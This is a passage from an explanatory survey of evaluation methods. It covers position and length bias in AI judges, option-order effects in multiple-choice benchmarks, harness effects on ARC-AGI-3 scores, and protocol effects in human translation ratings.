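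However, part of the link between gap and consistency follows from how the gap is defined. An inconsistent pair counts as half a win, which pulls the overall win rate towards ½ and reduces the measured gap. The gap can therefore never exceed half the consistency. For example, a chatbot with a measured gap of 0.45 must have a consistency of at least 90%, regardless of the judge.

A small gap between a chatbot and the baseline does not imply that the judge is inconsistent. If the chatbot won half the questions in both orders and lost the other half in both orders, the gap would be zero and the judge would be perfectly consistent. It is therefore informative that judges were much less consistent than this on close matches. A separate measure of the gap, such as human ratings, would have shown how much less consistent they were. Even then, lower consistency on close matches would not show that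 β itself grows when answers are alike.

The direction of the bias also varied. GPT-4 leaned very slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's β on one task and assume it holds on another.

### Judges in 2026

Newer judges flip less often, but not all of them are reliable. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero in March and April 2026. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the win rate of the answer shown first, across both orders. On MT-Bench, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

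They also measured flip rates for 17 of the judges, counting any change of verdict as a flip. The average was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions where one answer is objectively correct. The table shows six judges, with the share of JudgeBench pairs in which each picked the correct answer.

| Judge | Bias index, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Correct, JudgeBench |
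|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |

The JudgeBench results suggest that flip rates depend on how large the quality gap looks to the judge. A correct answer is clearly better than a wrong one, but GPT-4o-mini's flip rate triples on these pairs, presumably because it often cannot identify the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always can, and they flip less often than on MT-Bench. In the model, d is therefore the gap as the judge perceives it, so two systems that differ clearly in quality can still be a close pair for a weak judge.

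The bias index is harder to interpret than the flip rate. If every verdict named a winner, the index could not exceed half the flip rate, but for Qwen 3 8B it is slightly larger than the flip rate itself. Ties may explain this. A judge that declared a tie in 38% of comparisons and split the rest evenly would pick the first position in 31% of comparisons, which gives an index of 0.19 even without position bias. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning, so judges that reason before they answer may behave differently.

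Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges. Given the same answers in the same order, it almost always repeated its verdict (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but reversing the order changed its verdict on 19% of pairs. Repeating a comparison in a fixed order therefore cannot reveal position bias.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied repeated judgments more closely, with two OpenAI judges, 29 pairs of answers and 50 runs per pair. The pairs were close in quality, with the two sides averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges graded the answers separately. On average, 13.6% of runs departed from the judge's majority verdict. Yagubyan calls this a flip rate, but the order of the answers varied at random between runs, so the figure reflects both position effects and chance and is not comparable to the flip rates above.

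The study also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of the 29 pairs, which is statistically significant, and GPT-4.1-mini on 17, which is not. This is weak evidence of position bias because the figures count majorities for "response A", which should have come first only about half the time if the order was random. GPT-4o-mini had also written every response A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that it may have favoured its own answers.

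### Estimating β

An evaluator who tests only one order observes d + β, the quality difference plus the position bias, and cannot separate the two. Swapping the order gives d − β. Half the sum of the two results is d, and half their difference is β.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical model on this principle. It uses human labels and an AI judge's verdicts in both orders to estimate the quality gap for each pair, each human rater's habits and each judge's position term, β. Judges usually return a verdict rather than a probability, so a single swap provides little information and a precise estimate of β requires many pairs.

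They applied it to three judges that compared news summaries from SummEval. The table shows their estimates, doubled to match the scale used above, and what each implies for two equally good summaries when ties are left out. A negative value means the judge favours the second position.

| Judge | Estimated β | Win rate of the second of two equal summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 55% |
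| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 99% |

The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is compatible with no bias, while the estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 is so large that position outweighs almost any difference in quality. The raw counts also show this bias. Among 908 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues classed as biased, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary both times in 794 and the first both times in one. But on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a bias index of only 0.041 and a flip rate of 12% for the same model. The two studies used different prompts and measures, but a difference this large suggests that the bias depends heavily on the task.

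Zhang and colleagues argue that combining judges with different biases lets their position effects cancel. The effects can cancel only if the biases run in opposite directions, but all three estimates here show a bias towards the second position. A panel of these judges would still lean towards the second summary if it saw the summaries in only one order.

### Order effects in rubrics and error reports

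Position bias may still occur when the judge grades one answer at a time, because a grading prompt has an order too. The prompt often includes a *rubric*, a list that describes what each score means, and the judge in effect chooses from that list.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight judges on rubrics with five scores. They presented each rubric in ten orders, with every score appearing equally often in every position. Without position bias, a judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On the SummEval summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B chose each position about equally often.

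When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as fluency and relevance, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. The effect was significant in 58 of 60 tests, and the largest change in a criterion's average score was 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

Grading two systems with the same rubric in the same order cancels some of this bias, but not always enough to preserve the ranking of close answers. Xu and colleagues compared scores from one fixed order with scores averaged over the ten orders, and found that the best of four answers changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the data. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall position preference, the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. When the leading answers have nearly equal scores, small shifts in individual scores can change which one ranks first.

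*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a translation study, found no statistically significant difference when it reversed the order of the translations shown to an AI judge. The judge received two Russian translations of the same English text and was asked for a separate report on the errors in each. The study tried GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges.

This result is consistent with the others because the judge did not have to pick a winner. Listing errors ties each assessment to particular words in the translation, which may reduce the influence of a vague preference. However, the study mainly measures how well the reports match those of expert linguists on average, and such averages can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions. With 300 pairs of translations, a difference of a few percentage points could also go undetected. Popov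 and colleagues' result makes error reports a promising way to reduce position bias, but counting reversed verdicts would test this more directly.

### Random order, both orders and ties

The simplest remedy is to choose the order at random for each comparison. Another is to run every comparison in both orders and average the verdicts, which takes twice as many judgments. In expectation, both give A the same win rate, [σ(d + β) + σ(d − β)] / 2. This is above 50% exactly when σ(d + β) > 1 − σ(d − β) = σ(β − d). Since σ is increasing, this means d + β > β − d, or d > 0. So A's expected win rate is above 50% exactly when A is the better answer, however strong the position bias is.

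Averaging the two orders always gives a win rate closer to 50% than an unbiased judge would give. With d = 0.2, an unbiased judge would give A 55.0% of the wins. The average is 53.9% with β = 1 (from 76.9% and 31.0%) and 50.9% with β = 3. With d = 3 and β = 1, the average is 93.1%, compared with 95.3% for an unbiased judge. A smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. The next table shows the probability that 1,000 judgments identify A as the better system if every item has the same gap of 0.2.

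| Pull of first position β | Average win rate of A | Right verdict, 1,000 items in random order | Right verdict, 500 items in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 53.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 72% | 91% |

Randomizing the order turns position bias into chance error, which more data can reduce, but a strongly biased judge requires far more data. Running both orders on every item removes some of that chance error because each system comes first equally often. This takes two judgments per item, so the same budget covers half as many items. If items differ a great deal and the position bias is mild, judging more items once each can be a better use of the budget.

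Zheng and colleagues preferred a rule that awards a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and otherwise declares a tie. If a tie counts as half a win and every verdict names a winner, this rule gives the same win rate as averaging over the two orders, because a flipped pair contributes one win and one loss to the average. Discarding the flipped pairs instead gives A a win rate of σ(2d) under the model, whatever β is. For d = 0.2 that is 59.9%, which overstates the true 55.0%.

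The tie rule can also change which system wins when the gap varies from item to item. Suppose A is slightly better on 60 items and B is plainly better on the other 40. A judge that always picked the better answer would give A 60 wins and B 40. If a judge's position bias exceeds A's small leads but not B's large ones, its verdict flips on A's 60 items when the answers are swapped, so A gets no wins, B gets 40, and 60 items are ties. That is an error if the better system is the one that wins more often, but not if large differences should count for more than small ones. Averaging both orders also puts B ahead, by 70 points to 30.

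For rubrics, which have more than two positions, random orders work about as well as balanced ones. Xu and colleagues found that using three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human scores that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. The improvement occurred mostly in judges with a strong bias. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect, but adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

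### Calibration

Averaging shrinks the lead because it is done on probabilities, after the S-shaped curve has been applied. An evaluator who has the judge's probabilities can avoid this by converting them back to the original scale before averaging. For the close pair with β = 1, 76.9% and 31.0% convert to 1.2 and −0.8, which average to 0.2. Converting 0.2 to a probability gives the correct 55.0%.

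*Calibration* methods use this kind of correction. CalibraEval (Haitao Li and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the probabilities that a judge assigns to the options so that they depend less on position. It needs no human labels and preserves the ranking of the probabilities. BayesJudge also works with verdicts alone, but it needs many swapped pairs. In a simulation with one unbiased judge and one strongly biased judge, Zhang and colleagues recovered both position terms closely.

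Methods that need probabilities can be hard to use in practice, since most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not supply them. A correction also depends on its assumptions about β. BayesJudge gives each judge one fixed position term, but the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show how badly a value from one task could fit another. Calibrating on swapped pairs from the same evaluation avoids that problem, but β may still vary between items. Averaging over both orders is cruder, but in the model it identifies the better answer even if β differs on every item.

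### Consistent judges can be wrong

An order swap tests only whether the verdict depends on position. Suppose a judge also adds an amount b to A's side for a reason unrelated to quality, such as A's writing style. A now wins with probability σ(d + b + β) when it comes first and σ(d + b − β) when it comes second. Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of coming first, but the average verdict still depends on the sign of d + b, not d. If d is 0.2 and b is −0.5, B wins on average although A is better. If this judge has no position bias and always gives its likelier verdict, it will pick B in both orders and have a position consistency of 100%.

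In Norman and colleagues' JudgeBench results, GPT-5.4 flipped its verdict less often than Minimax M2.7 (10.5% of pairs against 15.6%) but also picked the correct answer less often (81.2% against 86.8%). An evaluator who chose between them by consistency would have chosen the less accurate judge.

For the same reason, making a judge more consistent may not improve its verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to GPT-4's prompt, its consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%. They did not adopt the change, partly because it made each call four times as expensive, and they warned that the samples might introduce new biases.

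Correcting for position also leaves open whose preferences a judge should match. Zhang and colleagues used BayesJudge to predict the verdicts of individual human raters on SummEval, with and without the AI judge's position-corrected verdicts. Including the judge's verdicts raised accuracy for experts from 43.7% to 65.3% but lowered it for crowdworkers from 68.9% to 42.3%.

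## Experiments on length, layout and test setup

To measure presentation effects such as a judge's preference for long answers, researchers have to change the answers or the prompt around them and see whether the verdicts change. Swapping the order of the answers cannot reveal a preference for length. The scores of the systems under test also depend on how a question is laid out and what software surrounds the model.

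### From length to position

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four AI judges then compared the summaries two at a time, in both orders. The target length was a tenth of the article, but the models often missed it. The share of first drafts within 10% of the target was 60% for GPT-OSS-120B but only 7% for GLM-4.5-Air. When the judges compared these first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs.

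To even out the lengths, a program counted the words in each draft and prompted the model to rewrite it, giving the distance from the target, until the summary was within 10% of the target length. After 100 attempts, 4 of the 800 summaries were still outside that range. Among the new summaries, the longer one won about 57% of decided pairs. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

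The drop from 74% to 57% probably overstates the judges' bias. GLM-4.5-Air's typical first draft was only 23% of the target length, and the feedback suggested adding important details. Some of the longer first drafts may have won because they were more informative, and the rewriting removed that advantage along with any that came from length itself.

When the summaries were matched in length, their order decided many verdicts. The judges had to name a winner, and their flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. Zarei and colleagues also tested placing the article before or after the two summaries. The table shows how often each judge picked the same position in both orders of the summaries, depending on whether that position was next to the article.

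| Judge | Article first: next to article | Article first: other position | Article last: next to article | Article last: other position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 25.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 35.8% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 40.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 12.3% | 11.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore favoured the first summary when the article came first and the second summary when the article came last. An evaluator who measured the model's position bias with only one layout would predict the wrong direction for the other, even with the same task and texts.

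Some flips are due to chance. When Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts, GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 4%, so nearly all of their flips came from the order. GPT-OSS-120B changed 15%. An unbiased judge with that much randomness would flip about as often, which is more than half of GPT-OSS-120B's flip rate with the article last.

The study reports flip rates only for the length-matched summaries, so it does not show that position bias grew after the rewriting. Matching lengths can make the judge's choice depend on order even if position bias stays the same. For the close pair in the model of the order swap (d = 0.2, β = 1), if A's extra length adds 1.5 to its side, the sums are 2.7 when A comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, so the judge favours A in either order. Without the length advantage, the sums are 1.2 and −0.8, so the favourite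 depends on the order. The position bias is the same in both cases, but in the first, the length bias is strong enough to keep it from changing the judge's choice.

### Why flipped pairs look like the rest

The flipped pairs were more alike than the consistent ones, as one might expect if position matters most when two summaries are close, but the difference was very small. On a measure of textual similarity with a maximum of 1, flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and consistent pairs 0.868. In three of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the flipped pairs were slightly less similar. A second measure, which compares the structure of meaning (roughly, who did what to whom), gave 0.375 for flipped pairs and 0.371 for consistent pairs.

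Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges use position as a fallback. The two summaries in each pair covered the same article at nearly the same length, so a judge that had to pick a winner had little else to go on. This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that the quality gap strongly predicts flips.

However, similarity in text is different from similarity in quality. Two summaries can differ by a single word and still be far apart in quality if that word is a wrong number, and two summaries that report different findings from the article can be equally useful. The pairs were also all so alike that similarity varied too little to predict much. The two studies can therefore both be right.

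The similarity result is compatible with the fallback explanation but does little to support it. Two other versions of the experiment support it better. When judges could declare a tie, the pairs they called equal in both orders were clearly more similar (0.893) than the pairs they decided in both orders (0.865). When judges had to pick a winner separately on each of four criteria, including fluency, they flipped more often than on overall quality in seven of eight cases. GPT-4o-mini flipped on as many as 82% of these comparisons. Current models all write fluently, so judges have little basis for choosing a winner on fluency.

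Even so, a constant β would also produce flips on the same close pairs. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could add increasingly severe errors to one summary and estimate β at each level. If the bias is a fallback, β should shrink as the errors get worse.

### Ties and reflection

Zarei and colleagues let the judge answer "equal" instead of forcing a choice. On its own, this change increased *order disagreement* in six of eight cases. Order disagreement counts flips together with pairs that the judge called equal in one order but not the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, flips fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but another 26% became ties in just one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the new option, but the change in prompt wording still altered its choices, and its flip rate with the article first rose from 53% to 70%.

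The researchers then combined the tie option with *reflection*. The judge first assessed each summary separately for factual consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then compared the two summaries on each criterion, with access to both assessments. The combination cut order disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with judging by criterion without either.

That baseline is weak, because judging by criterion without either remedy is usually less consistent than asking which summary is better. The table therefore also includes that simpler method. The last column shows how often the combined method picked the same winner in both orders.

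| Judge and layout | Disagreement, one overall verdict | Disagreement, by criterion | Disagreement, by criterion with ties and reflection | Same winner both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 45.9% | 82.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1% | 40.3% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 48.6% | 49.9% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
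| GPT-OSS-120B, article first | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, article last | 23.7% | 34.1% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 32.7% | 37.5% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

The combined method beats a single overall verdict in seven of the eight cases. But much of the improvement comes from ties, since the judges called 51% to 67% of the comparisons equal in both orders. A judge that always answered "equal" would have no order disagreement, but it would be useless for choosing between two systems. With GPT-4o-mini and the article last, 200 articles leave about 18 consistent winners per criterion for each pair of models. If the better model wins 60% of those, it leads by about 11 to 7, which could easily happen by chance.

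The ties may still be right. GPT-OSS-120B found a consistent winner on about 65% of pairs for informativeness but only about 7% for fluency, which is plausible if the summaries differed in content but were all well written. The study had no human ratings, so it cannot show whether readers would also have called those pairs equal.

Allowing ties and balancing the answer order do not remove a judge's bias for or against a particular model. With both orders pooled, GPT-4o-mini gave Qwen3-235B a win rate 13 to 16 points above the other judges' average, while GPT-OSS-120B gave it one 10 to 15 points below.

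### Correcting for length by regression

An evaluator can estimate how much length affects the verdicts and subtract that effect, without rewriting the answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a test in which a model answers 805 instructions and an AI judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Both the judge and the baseline were versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Length easily influenced the original test's results. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

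Their correction fits a regression to the judge's preferences. With the baseline's own terms folded into the model's, it is

P(model beats baseline) = σ(q + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ)

- q is the model's general strength relative to the baseline.
- Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of such differences.
- φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less.
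- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ adjusts for how the model does on instructions of that difficulty.

To obtain the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages σ(q + ψγ) over all the instructions. In an invented example that ignores difficulty, a model has q = −0.2 and φ = 0.6, and each of its answers is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46, so the observed win rate is σ(0.26), or 56%. Without the length term, the win rate is σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the correction changes the result from a win over the baseline to a loss.

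The length correction also reversed the order of two neighbours on the real leaderboard. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat had a win rate of 26.5% against the baseline, while GPT-4, whose answers were somewhat shorter, had 23.6%. After the correction, GPT-4 led by 38.1% to 36.6%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction against Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous models. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The result is encouraging, but a correlation across models of very different quality is weak evidence about close pairs, as Mathur and colleagues showed for translation metrics. Arena voters may also prefer long answers.

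The correction also removed only part of the effect of length. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 still scored 21.6% when told to be concise and 33.8% when told to give detail. That 12-point difference is more than twice its lead over Claude 2.1 under ordinary prompts (30.2% against 25.3%).

### When extra length is useful

The main objection to the correction is that extra length may reflect real quality. A longer answer can win because the judge favors length, or because it includes a step, a warning or an example that the shorter one lacks. The coefficient φ combines both effects, so setting the length term to zero removes both. In the invented example, suppose half of the 0.46 reflects useful content. The fair win rate is then σ(−0.2 + 0.23), or just under 51%. The uncorrected rate of 56% exaggerates the model's lead, and the corrected rate of 45% wrongly puts it behind.

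*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a paper on training methods, points out that the regression also needs both long and short answers from every model to give a reliable estimate, and that AlpacaEval does not check for them. The paper calls this requirement the positivity assumption. Suppose a model's answers are always so much longer than the baseline's that tanh(Δ/s) is close to 1, and it wins 60% of the time. The data then determine only the sum q + φ, at about 0.4. The length-controlled win rate is 60% if q is 0.4 and φ is zero, but 50% if q is zero and φ is 0.4, and both versions fit the data equally well.

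In such a case the answer depends on the mild penalty that Dubois and colleagues placed on large values of φ, which shifts the estimate towards attributing the result to the model rather than to length. They added the penalty to stop developers from truncating the answers a model does badly on so that the correction would attribute the low scores to length.

When answers lack this variation in length, evaluators can create it by prompting for shorter and longer ones. Zarei and colleagues' rewriting allows direct comparisons at equal length, but between texts that the models would not have written unprompted. Comparing at equal length suits a news digest with fixed space. For a chatbot that can choose how much to write, judging the right length is part of the task, so equalising it removes something that users care about. Regressions that adjust for headings, lists and other formatting, which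 some public leaderboards use, have the same problem.

### Labels and order in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests avoid these problems with judges because a program can check the chosen letter, but the layout of the questions can affect how systems answer. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) measured this effect with 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question had four random answers, one arbitrarily marked correct, so a model that only guessed would score 25%.

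Each prompt included five solved examples before the question, as is common in such tests. The researchers moved the correct answer to one chosen position in both the examples and the question. Some of the 13 open models then had median scores above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS's reasoning explicitly referred to the earlier answers, while Qwen3-8B consistently scored above 50% without mentioning them. The pattern was unusually easy to find, since real tests normally spread the correct answers over all the positions.

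To remove these cues, Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, which a small language model matched to the nearest option. On the nonsense questions, median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points, though some models stayed near 50%. On five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy across arrangements fell to about a third of its former level on average. It fell by more than 90% for Nemotron 3 Nano but not at all for one Qwen model, and it barely fell on average on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

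On MMLU-Pro, many models did best with the answer options in their original order, even when dashes replaced the letters. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to the models relying on position. Models trained on the published questions might show the same pattern.

Score differences between arrangements of the options are random error only if the evaluator reshuffles the options. A published benchmark usually has one arrangement, which everyone reuses. Suppose model A scores 74% on that arrangement but averages 71% over all arrangements, while model B scores 72% on both measures. Every rerun of the published test will put A ahead, although B is better on average. Reshuffling the options for each run would turn this bias into variance, as randomising the order does for AI judges.

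Consistency can be as misleading here as it is with judges. On most of the benchmarks, models answered more consistently across arrangements in the standard lettered format, because following the pattern in the examples also produces consistent answers.

### Memory, tools and computing effort

In tests of AI agents, which act step by step, results also depend on the *harness*, the software around the model that determines what tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. The harness's effect is unusually well documented on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Models play simple games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. Their scores depend on how few actions they need compared with people.

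In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Anthropic's model. OpenAI found that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company retained the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises old messages instead of dropping them. Sol also produced only about a sixth as much output with these settings.

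The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* covers the dispute that followed. Sol scored 38.3% with its developer's preferred settings, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the generic harness. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. But a shared harness can still favour one model. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it may hurt them more than models trained differently.

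ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness adds the provider's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model computes before it acts. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

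| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. How much extra computation helps therefore depends on the model's memory. Higher effort does not always cost more, as the Standard run with maximum effort cost about $26,000 and the one with no reasoning cost almost $50,000.

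The gaps between the leading models are often much smaller than these differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index uses a different scale from ARC-AGI-3, but the next generation of models can be compared directly on that test.

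In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, a minimal interface, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, so Fable 5.2 leads by about 9 points when both models use it. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, however, GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.7%. The page does not list the setup for each score, but Fable's 97.7% presumably also comes from a setup with its provider's memory features.

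If so, the richer setup raised Astra's score by about 30 points and Fable's by about 19, which was enough to reverse their order. Astra's 2.3-point lead is weak evidence that it is the better player, because ARC Prize runs each test only once and a score of 100% leaves no room to show a larger lead.

### Which setup answers which question

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. A company choosing between finished products needs the Provider Adapter results, because those products already have the features switched on. The Standard harness is closer to the situation of a developer whose software must work with models from several providers and can pass only visible notes between steps.

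Tools raise the same issue. ARC Prize normally doesn't let models run code. When it tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that did, the model wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter. But the combined performance is the relevant measure for someone who will use the model with a code interpreter.

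Scores from different setups cannot be compared as if only the model had changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far better than Sol, but about 40% of the apparent improvement came from the change of harness.

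## Human rating campaigns: repeated evaluations and tests of the protocol

Human ratings also depend on the setup, although Wei and Jia treated them as unbiased. A campaign's organisers decide who rates, how much of each text the raters see and which outputs each rater receives. Any of these choices can help one system more than another. Researchers have measured such effects by having people rate the same outputs again under a different protocol, most famously after a 2018 claim about machine translation.

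### The claim of human parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), a team at Microsoft, reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Their paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined *human parity* as no significant difference between people's quality scores for machine translations and their scores for human ones.

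The team took its sentences from WMT's 2017 test set and hired bilingual crowd workers, who saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time. They rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100. The nine sets of translations included three versions of Microsoft's new system and a human benchmark by professionals who had translated from scratch. To allow for harsh and lenient raters, the team converted each score to a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations above or below that rater's average.

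Hassan and colleagues ran six evaluations, three on the same sample of sentences and one on each of three new samples. Each evaluation collected at least 600 ratings per system. The table compares average z-scores for the human benchmark and for Combo-6, the version of the system with the best overall result.

| Evaluation | Human benchmark | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, first round | 0.186 | 0.256 |
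| Sample 1, second round | 0.233 | 0.225 |
| Sample 1, third round | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Sample 2 | 0.212 | 0.177 |
| Sample 3 | 0.251 | 0.147 |
| Sample 4 | 0.254 | 0.179 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The headline result pools the three rounds on sample 1, where Combo-6 leads by 0.237 to 0.220.

A non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality, because collecting too few ratings can also produce one. With 610 ratings per system, a true gap of 0.1 standard deviations would reach significance only about 40% of the time. The human benchmark scored higher than Combo-6 on all three fresh samples, by 0.07 on average. If the samples were pooled and the ratings were independent, that lead would be about two standard errors, which is borderline significant. This calculation is rough because three raters scored each translation and pooling different samples can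 distort the z-scores, which is why Hassan and colleagues avoided it.

The six evaluations guard against an unlucky draw of raters or sentences. But they all used the same protocol, so any bias in it would have affected all six.

### Whole articles instead of single sentences

Two teams re-evaluated Microsoft's translations within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that rating sentences in isolation hid the machine's mistakes. The system translated each sentence separately, and in one six-sentence article it gave the same app three different names. A rater who sees only one of those sentences can't notice the inconsistency.

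Professional translators chose between the human and the machine translation, with ties allowed. Some raters saw the Chinese source and judged accuracy, while others saw only the English and judged fluency. Each rater judged both single sentences and whole articles. The percentages below are shares of all judgments.

| Question | Unit | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
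| Accuracy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the professionals showed no significant preference, like Microsoft's crowd workers, but they significantly preferred the human translation when they read whole articles. Excluding ties, the human translation's share of the votes rose from 45.5% to 58.4%, about 2.5 standard errors if the votes were independent. On fluency, the professionals significantly preferred the human translation even for single sentences, so the question that raters answer can matter as much as the amount of text they see.

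### The original language of the text

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that only half of the test sentences came from Chinese news. Journalists had written the other half in English, and WMT's organisers had it translated into Chinese. Microsoft's system then translated it back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and in samples of equal size, the originally Chinese half had a vocabulary about 13% more varied than the translated half.

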